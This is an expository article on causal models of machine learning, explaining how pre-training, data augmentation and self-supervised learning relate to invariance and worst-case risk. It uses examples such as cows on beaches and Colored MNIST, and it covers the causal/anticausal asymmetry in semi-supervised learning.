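# Causal explanations of self-supervised learning, data augmentation and pre-training

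## Causal models and the three training techniques

Self-supervised learning, data augmentation and pre-training are three common techniques for training machine-learning models. Self-supervised learning uses unlabelled data. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, and pre-training trains a model on a large, varied dataset before it is applied to the task of interest. All three often make a model more robust, meaning it stays accurate when the data change. One family of explanations attributes this to causation. Some of the causal processes that produce data stay the same from place to place while others vary, and a model that relies on the stable ones should stay accurate when the others change. Stating this claim precisely requires the language of causal modelling, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Models* traces to the American biologist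 Sewall Wright in the 1920s.

### The cow on the beach

Suppose a classifier is trained to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels stand in desert. It does well on similar photographs but fails on a cow on a sandy beach, because it learned the shortcut that green landscapes mean cows and beige landscapes mean camels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents this as a thought experiment. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows real photographs of cows on beaches beside the labels that a commercial image-recognition service returned. For one photograph, the top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow.

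Why do animal and landscape go together in the first place? Grass does not turn an animal into a cow. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, suggest a common cause, the country where the photographer took the picture: Switzerland has many cows and much pasture, and few camels or deserts. In slightly simplified form, their account comes to four equations:

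country := U₁,  landscape := f(country, U₂),  animal := g(country, U₃),  image := h(landscape, animal, U₄)

This is a structural causal model, a set of equations that each define one variable in terms of its direct causes and independent noise. The noise terms U₁ to U₄ stand for everything the model leaves out, such as the weather or the animal's posture. The sign := marks a one-way assignment, so the last equation cannot be rearranged to make the image a cause of the animal. Each function, or equivalently each conditional distribution P(effect | causes), is a mechanism. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here, arrows run from country to landscape and animal, and from landscape and animal to the image.

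Country is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate although neither affects the other. The confounder is hidden if the image files do not record the country. Because of confounding, seeing a landscape and changing it have different consequences. An intervention changes the mechanism of one or more variables and leaves the others unchanged. The notation do(landscape := pasture) means replacing the second equation with a constant, which deletes the arrow from country to landscape. Ilse and colleagues point out that intervening on the landscape in this example would require physically moving a cow to a desert.

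Suppose half the photographs come from a country where 90% of the animals are cows and 90% of the landscapes are pasture, and half from a country where both figures are 10%, with animal and landscape independent within each country. A photograph that shows pasture then comes from the first country with probability 0.9, so the chance that it shows a cow is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If photographers laid turf under every animal in both countries, the chance of a cow given pasture would be 0.5, the same as the overall chance of a cow without the turf. In symbols, P(cow | pasture) = 0.82, while P(cow | do(pasture)) = P(cow) = 0.5. A classifier that learned the first probability would overestimate the chance of a cow in the photographs with added turf.

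### Observing, intervening and asking what would have been

A model with only two variables separates the three kinds of question that a structural causal model can answer. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, use this one:

X := U,  Y := 3X + V

where U and V are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. X causes Y and nothing confounds them, so setting X to 1 and merely observing that X is 1 lead to the same prediction for Y, a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1. In the other direction they come apart. Someone who observes Y = 6.5 can infer that X was probably close to 1.95 (the conditional distribution has mean 0.3 × 6.5 and variance 0.1). Someone who forces Y to be 6.5 learns nothing about X, which keeps its mean of 0 and variance of 1.

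A counterfactual is what one observed case would have been under an intervention, with its noise terms kept fixed. Suppose the observation is X = 2 and Y = 6.5, and we want to know what Y would have been had X been 1. The first step is to recover the noise from the observation, which gives U = 2 and V = 6.5 − 3 × 2 = 0.5. The second is to replace the equation for X with X := 1. The third is to run the model again with the recovered noise, which gives Y = 3 × 1 + 0.5 = 3.5. The answer is a single number rather than a distribution because the observation determines the noise. For the photographs, the counterfactual is the same picture, with the same cow in the same posture and light, but standing on sand. Nobody can observe counterfactuals, and Schölkopf and von Kügelgen acknowledge that some critics consider them unscientific for that reason. Computing one requires the equations themselves,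 not just the graph and the conditional distributions, because different equations can yield the same distributions but different counterfactuals.

### Separate mechanisms

When the noise terms are independent and the graph has no cycles, the joint distribution of all the variables splits into one factor per mechanism:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | causes of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | causes of Xₙ)

For the photographs, this causal factorisation is P(country) × P(landscape | country) × P(animal | country) × P(image | landscape, animal). The same distribution has many other factorisations, such as one that starts with P(image) and continues with P(animal | image), but only the causal one has factors that correspond to processes in the world. A classifier estimates P(animal | image), which depends on all four causal factors and changes when any of them changes.

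This matters in practice when circumstances change. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature, and the two countries have different spreads of altitude. P(altitude) therefore differs between them, but P(temperature | altitude) should be much the same because it reflects the physics of air. The opposite factorisation, into P(temperature) and P(altitude | temperature), has no such reusable part.

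The principle of independent causal mechanisms generalises the example to say that the mechanisms that generate a system do not inform or influence one another. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these two conditions. Mechanisms do not influence one another if changing one leaves the others unchanged. They do not inform one another if knowing some of them gives no information about another. The paper formalises this second condition through compression, so that describing two independent mechanisms together takes as much space as describing them separately. The variables can still be statistically dependent, as altitude and temperature are, even though the distribution of altitudes and the physics of air are independent mechanisms.

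The same article adds the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which says that small changes in a distribution usually alter only a few of the causal factors. If the photographer visits another country, P(country) changes but the camera's optics do not. The hypothesis is an empirical claim that goes beyond the principle. Mechanisms that can change separately may still all change in the same year, as when a hospital replaces its scanners, staff and admission rules together. Current work tends to treat the hypothesis openly as an assumption. *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (2025) assumes that data come from several sources that share most of their mechanisms, so a learner needs to compress the shared ones only once. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) includes the hypothesis in its statistical model as a prior, with a small expected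 probability that any given mechanism shifts in a new domain.

### Environments and the direction of prediction

An environment is a set of circumstances, such as a place, a time or an instrument, that yields its own data distribution. Causal accounts model it as the result of interventions, which need not be deliberate. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture, compared with 90% from another. The association is strong in both countries, but the difference in strength suggests that it is not a property of cows themselves. A spurious feature is one that correlates with the target in the training data through a relation that need not hold in other environments. Whether a feature counts as spurious therefore depends on which environments are considered, and a classifier that will only sort pictures from a single Swiss valley can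 rely on the pasture without losing accuracy.

With environments in hand, one can separate two achievements that both go by the name of generalisation. Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation: choose the model f with the lowest average loss on the m training examples,

(1/m) × [loss(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + loss(yₘ, f(xₘ))]

The standard guarantees for this procedure apply only to fresh samples from the training distribution, so they do not cover robustness to new environments, which means low loss on samples from a different distribution. The main study by Beery and colleagues tested the two cases separately, using pictures from camera traps, which stay in one place and take a picture when an animal passes. They trained on images from ten cameras, then tested on images that the same cameras took on other days (roughly, fresh samples) and on images from nine cameras absent from training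 (new environments). *WildIng* (2026) pairs these pictures from the American Southwest with others from the Serengeti to test models under a change of continent. A demanding measure of robustness is the worst-case risk, which is a model's largest expected loss over a stated set of environments.

The direction of the arrows matters too. Prediction is causal when it goes from causes to effect, as in using a gene's DNA sequence to predict how a cell will splice it, and anticausal when it goes from effect back to cause. Anticausal prediction is very common. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing et al., 2012) gives handwritten digits as the standard case. A person's intention to write a 7 causes the hand movements that produce the image, and a classifier must recover the 7 from that image.

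In the two-variable model, suppose the variance of X falls from 1 to 0.1 while the mechanism for Y stays the same. The best linear rule for predicting Y from X still multiplies X by 3, but the best linear rule for predicting X from Y now multiplies Y by about 0.16 instead of 0.3. An anticausal predictor can therefore become outdated even when the mechanism linking the two variables hasn't changed.

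The causal direction of a task is not always obvious. Schölkopf and colleagues (2021) describe three ways to collect the same digit dataset. An experimenter may give a writer a list of digits to write, in which case the label causes the image. The writer may instead choose the digits and record them, so that the label and image are both effects of the choice. Or someone may label finished images, in which case the image causes the label. Ilse and colleagues treat most image classification as anticausal. That is reasonable for photographs of cows, because the animal's species is fixed before the photograph is taken, but it is an assumption about the origin of the labels that cannot be confirmed from the pixels alone.

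### The three techniques

Self-supervised learning trains a model on a proxy task (often called a "pretext task"), whose labels a program generates from the data without human annotators. The aim is to learn a representation (a list of numbers for each input) that will be useful for tasks not yet known. *Lifelong Representations* (Masip, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, 2026) sorts current methods for images into contrastive, non-contrastive and masked-modelling families. Contrastive methods start from a positive pair, two views that the model must represent alike. In SimCLR, a well-known method described in *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023), the views are two altered copies of one image, made by random resizing, cropping, colour changes and blurring. The loss falls as the representations of the two copies move closer together and further from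 those of other images in the batch. Without the comparison with other images, the model could minimise the loss by giving every image the same representation. Non-contrastive methods drop this comparison and prevent the collapse by other means. What the model learns from a positive pair depends on which latent factors (unobserved variables such as shape or lighting) the two views always share, called the content, and which may differ, called the style.

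Masked prediction hides part of an input and trains the model to fill it in. With text, the model predicts a removed word from the words around it. With images, a masked autoencoder receives some of the patches and reconstructs the missing ones. This method needs no pairs because the supervision comes from how the parts of a sentence or scene constrain one another.

Semi-supervised learning is different from self-supervised learning, despite the similar name. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning* (van Engelen and Hoos, 2020) defines it as using both labelled and unlabelled data for a given learning task. With a thousand labelled photographs of cows and camels and a million unlabelled ones, a semi-supervised method would use the million to improve the cow and camel classifier directly. A self-supervised method could begin with no labels, before anyone had decided to classify cows and camels.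 The distinction is less clear once a self-supervised model goes on to learn from a few labelled examples, since the whole procedure has then used both kinds of data.

Data augmentation generates new training examples by modifying existing ones. For images, *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) lists flips, colour changes, crops, rotations and other geometric distortions, added noise, filters and random masking. In supervised training each altered copy keeps the label of its original, so an image of a cow shifted a few pixels to the left or tinted slightly brown is still labelled "cow". Choosing an alteration therefore means assuming that the label does not depend on what is altered. Changing colours is harmless when the task is to tell cows from camels, but it removes information needed to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

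Pre-training followed by fine-tuning divides learning into two stages. A model first trains on a large and varied dataset, then continues training on the target task, usually with far fewer examples. The first stage can be self-supervised, as it is for language models that learn from unlabelled text, or supervised. Beery and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned it on their camera-trap images with random crops, horizontal flips and colour distortion. Their classifier therefore combined pre-training with augmentation but used no self-supervision. The two stages can also be combined. *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) compares the usual sequence with joint training, in which the model minimises a self-supervised loss and a supervised loss at the same time.

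## One worst-case problem that the three techniques approximate

In the 2021 article that introduced the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, Schölkopf and colleagues also proposed that pre-training, data augmentation and self-supervised learning are all approximate ways to solve the same optimisation problem, which is to find the model with the lowest worst-case risk over the environments that a causal model allows. The three techniques require less information than an exact solution, which would need someone to write down the causal model and a list of possible interventions. This is rarely feasible for photographs or text.

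### From average loss to worst-case risk

Empirical risk minimisation takes account only of the training loss. What counts for a model f in a new environment e is its expected loss there:

R_e(f) = E_e[loss(Y, f(X))]

Here X is the input, Y is the target and E_e is the average over the distribution of environment e. If that distribution can be anything, a low training loss implies nothing about R_e(f). The proposal therefore fixes a causal graph and considers only the environments that certain interventions on it can produce. Call this set A, for "allowed". The worst-case risk is then

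R_worst(f) = max over e in A of R_e(f)

Schölkopf and colleagues motivate the restriction with the example of a lender that computes credit scores from applicants' debt and addresses. An applicant can raise their score by paying off debt or by moving to a richer neighbourhood, but probably only paying off debt makes repayment more likely. The set A then includes environments where people have moved to raise their scores, and a model that relies on addresses will do badly in some of them.

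Nobody has data from every environment in A. With samples from a smaller set T of training environments, the problem becomes

choose f to minimise: max over e in T of the average loss on the sample from e

Pre-training on a large, varied dataset enlarges T. Training is still empirical risk minimisation, so Schölkopf and colleagues expect a benefit only if the new data are diverse enough to contain information about other environments in A. Data augmentation adds artificial members to T. A program that shifts or rotates a photograph intervenes artificially on the object's position or orientation, and the model trains on a random sample of the results. Because the sample is random, training minimises the expected loss over the interventions instead of the maximum loss.

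Self-supervised learning fits the formula less easily. Without target labels, it cannot estimate the loss in any environment. The proposal uses it to learn about P(X), the distribution of the inputs.

### Colour against shape

Arjovsky and colleagues built a small dataset, Colored MNIST, on which we can calculate the effect of these substitutions. They started with MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. They labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped each label with probability 0.25, so the digit's shape agrees with the final label 75% of the time in every environment. They also coloured each digit red or green. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in a second of equal size, and 10% in the test environment.

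Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Across the pooled training data, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time. When shape and colour point to the same label, a classifier should choose that label. When they conflict, there are two possibilities:

- colour is right and shape is wrong, with probability 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.2125
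- shape is right and colour is wrong, with probability 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125

Ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that predicts from colour alone, so its accuracy is 85% in training and 10% at test. A classifier that used only shape would be 75% accurate in both.

More generally, if colour agrees with the label in a proportion c of the training data, colour wins the conflicts when c × 0.25 is greater than (1 − c) × 0.75, that is, when c is above 0.75. To see what richer data can do, suppose a fraction q of the training images comes from the reversed environment. Then

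c = 0.85 × (1 − q) + 0.10 × q = 0.85 − 0.75q

which falls below 0.75 once q exceeds 0.10/0.75, or about 13%. From there on ordinary training follows shape and scores 75% everywhere. More reversed data is not always better, though. If q exceeds 80%, c drops below 0.25 and the classifier starts to read colour backwards.

For augmentation, suppose a program recolours a random fraction r of the training images by tossing a coin. Colour agrees with the label in half of those, so

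c = 0.85 × (1 − r) + 0.50 × r = 0.85 − 0.35r

which falls below 0.75 once r exceeds 0.10/0.35, or about 29%. Here there is no upper limit, and recolouring every image is the safest choice. The method also needs no examples from the reversed environment. What it does need is a person who knows that colour is irrelevant, since randomising shape in the same way would push the classifier further towards colour.

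Passing the threshold changes the classifier's decisions, but its confidence still depends on colour. Kamath and colleagues code the labels as −1 and 1 and use half the squared error as the loss. The shape-only predictor then has a test loss of 0.375, a constant prediction of 0 has a loss of 0.5, and ordinary training has a loss of 0.985. With 30% of the images recoloured, the best predictor for the training data decides by shape, but its test loss is still about 0.71. It is overconfident when shape and colour agree, and in the reversed environment, when the two agree, both are usually wrong. The loss falls to 0.375 only when all the images are recoloured.

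Neural networks trained on the actual images behaved much as the two-bit version predicts. Arjovsky and colleagues found that a network trained in the ordinary way reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% at test. Shape and colour together allow at most 85% on fresh data from the training environments, so the network had presumably memorised some of the flipped labels. A network given only greyscale images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% at test.

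### Why a stable relation can be best in the worst case

Suppose the set A contains an environment in which colour is random. No classifier can beat 75% there, because only shape is informative. The best possible worst-case accuracy is therefore 75%, and the classifier that follows shape achieves 75% in every environment. The same holds if A contains only the 90% and 10% environments. A classifier that beat 75% in both would also beat it on an equal mixture of the two, which is impossible because colour carries no information in that mixture.

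Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) proved a general version in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*. They call a set of inputs invariant if the distribution of the target given those inputs is the same in all environments. If A contains every distribution that shares this conditional distribution (subject to a technical condition on densities), then predicting the mean of the target given the invariant inputs minimises the worst-case squared loss over A. The result requires A to be broad enough to include environments where the remaining inputs are useless.

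Narrowing A can reverse the conclusion. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, give an example in which the target Y is a fair coin toss and an adversary controls a switch. With the switch off, an input X₁ is an exact copy of Y. With it on, the copy has errors at some rate below one half, say 10%. The relation between X₁ and Y changes with the switch, so no informative set of inputs is invariant, and the invariant predictor does no better than chance. But X₁ matches Y at least 90% of the time whatever the adversary does. Kühne and colleagues prove that the invariant predictor is worst-case optimal when the interventions are strong enough to destroy the information in the inputs it leaves out, and they show that this result can fail without such conditions.

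The best stable inputs also need not be causes of the target. In the original Colored MNIST, the digit determines the label, so shape is a cause. Kamath and colleagues generate the label first and derive both shape and color from it, which makes shape an effect. The probabilities are the same, and following shape is the right policy in both versions, but in the second a rule restricted to causes would have no inputs to use. Kühne and colleagues prove that, in any given environment, a predictor based on a set called the stable blanket does at least as well as one based on the causes alone. The stable blanket consists of the target's causes, some of its effects, and the other causes of those effects. The effects it includes are those that interventions neither change directly nor reach through other effects of the target. Using everything stable is not always best, however. In *Which Invariance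 Should We Transfer?*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) found a case where a subset of the stable information has a lower worst-case risk than the whole, and gave a graphical condition that rules such cases out.

### Searching for invariance directly

Two methods try to infer the stable relations from the data instead of approximating the maximum. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced invariant causal prediction, which works on measured variables such as gene activities. For every subset of the inputs, it tests whether a regression of the target on that subset has the same coefficients and the same error distribution in all environments. It returns the inputs common to all subsets that pass. If no intervention acts on the target itself and the tests have a 5% error rate, the output contains only true causes with probability at least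 95%.

In one example from gene-knockout experiments, the activity of the gene YMR321C varies more in the experimental data than in the observational data, so the empty subset fails. Given the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference is no longer significant, so the subset containing only YPL273W passes.

The guarantee protects against false causes, but to maintain it, the method often returns nothing. With a single environment, the empty subset always passes, so the output is empty. The same would happen with the two bits of Colored MNIST. The labels are evenly split in every environment, so the empty subset and shape both pass, and their intersection is empty. For prediction, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues instead look for an invariant subset that predicts well, which here would be shape. Neither approach suits raw images, since individual pixels are not meaningful causes and the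 number of subsets doubles with each added input.

Invariant risk minimisation, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, replaces the choice of a subset with a learned representation Φ. It looks for a Φ and a classifier w that together solve

minimise the sum over e in T of R_e(w∘Φ), where w must be the best classifier on top of Φ in every training environment

A representation that contains colour fails the condition, which a shape-only representation meets, because the best classifier should give colour more weight in the 90% environment than in the 80% one. The method can therefore reject colour by comparing the environments, without any reversed examples.

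Because the condition is hard to enforce exactly, the practical version multiplies the model's output by a fixed factor of 1 and adds a penalty if changing that factor slightly would reduce the loss in any one environment. On Colored MNIST, this version reached 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% at test. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that linear invariant predictors carry over to all environments if the training environments are varied enough, but the number of training environments required grows with the number of input dimensions. They found no corresponding proof for nonlinear models.

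The practical version can also do worse than ordinary training. Kamath and colleagues changed the numbers so that shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. In a test environment where colour agrees 10% of the time, the exact method had a loss of 0.18, ordinary training 0.28 and the practical version 0.38. For nonlinear models, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a predictor that matches the best invariant one on all but a small fraction of the training observations. Its error rates can differ between training environments only on that fraction, so a penalty on such differences is very small. Kamath and colleagues note that this predictor does no better than ordinary training in environments far from the training ones.

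### An average is not a maximum

The case for pre-training and augmentation is weakest where it replaces the largest loss with the mean loss. If 5% of the Colored MNIST training data came from the reversed environment, a classifier that follows colour would still be 81% accurate overall, against 75% for one that follows shape. Ordinary training would therefore still produce a classifier that follows colour and is wrong on 90% of the reversed images. Minimising the largest loss over the three environments would select shape whatever their relative sizes. With the mean loss, the proportions of a pre-training dataset matter as well as its range.

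Restoring the maximum does not help if the decisive environment is missing. In the original training data, following colour is right 80% of the time in the worse environment, which still beats 75%. Arjovsky and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild conditions, minimising the largest loss over the training environments is equivalent to minimising some weighted average of their losses. Any weighted average of 80% and 90% is still above 75%. Augmentation lets the designer supply the missing cases. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022) took the maximum loss over all transformations that leave the causal features unchanged. They proved that this can yield a worst-case optimal model from a single training environment, a stronger guarantee than ordinary random augmentation provides.

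The worst-case risk may also be the wrong thing to minimise. The shape classifier gives up ten percentage points in the training environments to guard against a reversal that may never happen. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) argues that minimising the average risk is too fragile and minimising the worst case is too conservative. It treats environments as random draws and minimises a quantile of the risk, such as the level it stays below in 90% of environments. If only one environment in a hundred reversed the colours and the rest resembled the training environments, minimising this quantile would select the colour classifier. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of failure in the reversed environment, which the quantile does not reflect.

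### Environments outside the training data

Schölkopf and colleagues concede that if the training environments do not cover all the allowed ones, the additional error can be arbitrarily large. A three-variable model from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

Y := X₁ + noise,  X₂ := Y + noise

If the noise in Y has variance 10 and the noise in X₂ has variance 1, the best linear prediction of Y gives X₂ a weight of 10/11. An intervention that sets X₂ to one million causes an error of about 900,000 in this prediction, but doesn't affect a prediction from X₁ alone. Adding a second training environment in which the noise in Y has variance 20 slightly increases this error, because the best weight there is 20/21.

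Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, worked out the limits of robustness for linear models whose inputs shift between environments. If the test shift has a direction that never occurred in training, the data do not determine the worst-case risk, which can be infinite unless one assumes a bound on the causal coefficients. With a bound, even the best achievable risk grows linearly with the strength of the new shift. Anchor regression is designed to withstand shifts like those in training, but it deteriorates at the same rate as ordinary regression when all the shifts are in new directions. The best policy against a large new shift is to ignore the inputs along that direction.

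Even perfect invariance does not guarantee that a model will generalise to every new environment. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* that a model which ignores everything irrelevant to the label generalises optimally to a new environment, provided that every relevant factor there also occurred in training. A classifier that has learned to ignore landscape therefore has no such guarantee for a breed of cow whose shape it has never seen. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call the basic assumption, that a relation stable in training will remain stable later, strong and untestable on the training data. They doubt that anyone could prove a non-trivial result without such an assumption.

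### What P(X) leaves open

Schölkopf and colleagues do not derive a lower worst-case risk from learning P(X). They describe the design of proxy tasks as an open problem that the principle of independent causal mechanisms might help solve. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, even perfect knowledge of P(X) would give a learner no reason to prefer shape to colour. Shape and colour point to the same label 67.5% of the time in the pooled training data, and each bit on its own is evenly split. Swapping the two bits leaves this distribution unchanged, and the same is true within each environment.

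Real images are less symmetrical, and a self-supervised method may well favour one feature over the other. For instance, a contrastive method that recolours one copy in each positive pair would tend to discard colour. But the useful information then comes from the person who chose the recolouring, as it does in supervised augmentation.

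## When unlabelled data helps: predicting causes from effects

It is easier to tell whether P(X) contains anything useful for prediction when the task is fixed, as in semi-supervised learning. In their 2012 paper on causal and anticausal learning, Schölkopf and colleagues argued that unlabelled inputs may help when the target causes the input, but not when the input causes the target.

### The argument

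The argument rests on the principle of independent causal mechanisms and assumes that X and Y have no hidden common cause:

1. The learner wants to estimate P(Y | X), but unlabelled inputs provide information only about P(X).
2. Better knowledge of P(X) can improve the estimate of P(Y | X) only if the two distributions share information.
3. The distribution of a cause shares no information with the mechanism that turns the cause into its effect.
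4. If X causes Y, then P(X) is the distribution of the cause and P(Y | X) is the mechanism. They share no information, so unlabelled inputs do not help.
5. If Y causes X, then P(Y) and P(X | Y) are the distributions that share no information. P(X) and P(Y | X) each depend on both of them, so they may share information with each other, and unlabelled inputs may help.

Bayes' rule shows the dependence in the last step:

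P(X) = sum over y of P(y) × P(X | y),  P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y) / P(X)

The argument rules out a benefit from unlabelled data in causal prediction, but allows for one in anticausal prediction without guaranteeing it.

### The same clusters from two mechanisms

Suppose X is an animal's size on a standardised scale. Half the animals come from a normal distribution with mean −2 and half from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A large unlabelled sample shows two humps with a valley at 0.

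In the first task, Y is the animal's species, and each species produces one of the humps. A learner can split the animals at the valley, at 0, and then needs only one correct label per cluster. This rule misclassifies about 2.3% of animals, those that fall on the wrong side of 0, two standard deviations from their species' mean, and no other rule based on size does better.

In the second task, Y is the crate that an animal needs for transport. Animals above size 2 need the large crate, and the manufacturer chose that threshold without knowing anything about these animals. Labelling by cluster is wrong for every animal between sizes 0 and 2, which is about 25% of all the animals. A learner that always predicted the small crate would also be wrong 25% of the time.

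P(X) is the same in both tasks, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them. If the manufacturer had chosen 0 as the threshold, labelling by cluster would have been perfect, but nothing in the causal model makes that choice more likely than another.

The difference persists when the environment changes. Suppose 90% of the animals in a new region belong to the larger species. Unlabelled measurements reveal the new proportions, and moving the split from 0 to its new optimum of about −0.55 reduces the error from 2.3% to 1.2%. The crate threshold stays at 2, so new measurements cannot improve it. For this reason, *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025), a theory of adaptation to new domains with a few labelled and many unlabelled examples, covers only the anticausal case.

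### The assumptions behind the methods

Semi-supervised methods work by assuming some link between P(X) and P(Y | X). Three such assumptions are common:

- The cluster assumption is that inputs in the same cluster have the same label.
- The low-density assumption is that the boundary between classes runs through a region with few inputs.
- The smoothness assumption is that the predicted value changes little between nearby inputs where inputs are dense.

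All three are plausible when each class produces its own compact group of inputs, as the two species do. The crate rule violates them, because its threshold lies at the peak of a hump.

An anticausal task can violate them too. If the two species had mean sizes of −0.5 and 0.5, their humps would merge into one with its peak at 0, and the best boundary would run through the densest region. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work showing that relying on the cluster assumption can reduce accuracy even when each class follows a normal distribution.

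Co-training relies instead on the link between different features. It splits the features into two sets and trains a classifier on each, and each classifier then labels examples for the other. The method suits sets that are independent given the label. This is the case if the label causes both sets, or if one set causes the label and the label causes the other set, provided the sets have no other connection. The label is then the only source of dependence between them, so the way they vary together in unlabelled data carries information about the label.

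### Proofs in simplified settings

The 2012 paper contains no theorems, but *Semi-Supervised Interpolation in an Anticausal Learning Scenario* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2015) proves one for a case without noise. X and Y lie between 0 and 1, and Y = f(X) for an unknown increasing function f with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. The learner is given some points on the curve and must predict Y for a new X. The supervised baseline draws a straight line between the two neighbouring known points.

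Janzing and Schölkopf make "no shared information" precise by assuming that the density of the cause is uncorrelated with the slope of the function that maps the cause to the effect. Values of the effect are then concentrated where this function is flat, because a wide range of causes there leads to a narrow range of effects. The inverse function is steep in the same places, so the density of the effect is positively correlated with the slope of the inverse function, unless the function is a straight line.

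Someone predicting the cause from the effect can exploit this by expecting a steep curve wherever unlabelled inputs are dense. The semi-supervised rule raises the straight-line guess if the inputs are denser to the left of the new point than to the right, and lowers it in the opposite case. A number s controls the size of the correction. The loss is a squared error that gives more weight to mistakes close to known points. Summed over an endless series of guesses, it equals

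Var(f′) − 2s × Cov(f′, p) + s² × Var(p)

where f′ is the slope of f, p is the density of X, and the variances and covariance treat all points between 0 and 1 equally. The baseline has s = 0. In the causal direction the covariance is zero, so any correction adds to the loss unless the density is flat. In the anticausal direction the covariance is positive, so a small enough correction reduces the loss.

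A small example shows both directions. Suppose the effect rises slowly over the first half of the cause's range and quickly over the second half:

| Range of the cause | Density of the cause | Slope of effect against cause | Density of the effect | Slope of cause against effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to ¼ | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| ¼ to ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| ½ to ¾ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| ¾ to 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

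The cause is equally common in the flat and steep halves, so its density and the slope are uncorrelated. When predicting the cause from the effect, the best correction (s = ½) halves the baseline loss from 1/3 to 1/6. When predicting the effect from the cause, the same correction raises the baseline loss from 1/4 to 5/16.

The theorem covers only the total loss, so it does not show how many labelled points a learner needs before the correction helps. The correction also requires the exact density of X, and the best s depends on the unknown function, so Janzing and Schölkopf estimate s from earlier guesses. They call the setting an oversimplification, but it shows that one explicit assumption about cause and mechanism is enough to produce the asymmetry.

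Later proofs allow noise. In *On Causality in Domain Adaptation and Semi-Supervised Learning*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022) assume that the learner knows the general form of the distributions but not their parameters. They show that in anticausal learning the excess risk, which is the additional loss compared with the best possible predictor, typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of unlabelled inputs. In causal learning, only labelled examples reduce the excess risk.

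Unlabelled inputs do not always help, even when Y is the cause. Wu and colleagues point out that if X and Y are jointly normal, as in the earlier example Y := 3X + V, an equation in either direction fits the distribution equally well. The parameters of P(X) and P(Y | X) can then vary independently, so adding unlabelled inputs does not change the maximum-likelihood estimate of P(Y | X).

Geiger and Kern (2025), in *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning*, examine an apparent exception in the causal direction. In their model, Y is X plus noise. The learner starts with uncertain beliefs about the mean of X and the mean of the noise, each centred on 0 with variance 1. If the two beliefs have a correlation of 0.75 and the learner finds from a large number of unlabelled inputs that the mean of X is 1, it moves its estimate of the noise mean from 0 to 0.75 without seeing any values of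 Y. Geiger and Kern prove that any such change comes entirely from the assumed correlation, so unlabelled causes never alter beliefs about the mechanism if the initial beliefs are independent. In their simulations, correlated beliefs also slowed learning from labelled data.

### Benchmarks sorted by causal direction

To test the argument, Schölkopf and colleagues sorted published results by causal direction. They classed a dataset as anticausal or confounded if at least one feature was an effect of the target or shared a hidden cause with it. They classed it as causal if some features were causes of the target and none met either condition. They left out unclear cases.

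| Published results | Comparison | Anticausal or confounded datasets | Causal datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 classification datasets, 100 labels each | 11 semi-supervised methods against two supervised ones | most improved | one dataset, no significant improvement |
| 26 classification datasets | six classifiers with and without self-training | several improved | three datasets, no significant improvement |
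| 31 regression datasets | one regression method with and without unlabelled data | all seven improved (p = 0.0156) | nine datasets, little change (p = 0.6523) |

In self-training, a classifier labels the unlabelled inputs and then trains again on the enlarged dataset. Comparing a classifier with and without self-training is cleaner than the first comparison because the classifier is otherwise the same.

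The pattern fits the argument, but only four causal datasets support it in classification. Schölkopf and colleagues call their sorting of the classification datasets subjective, but they sorted the regression datasets before the analysis. The p-value of 0.0156 is the smallest their test can produce with seven datasets. Neither p-value comes from a test of whether the two groups differ.

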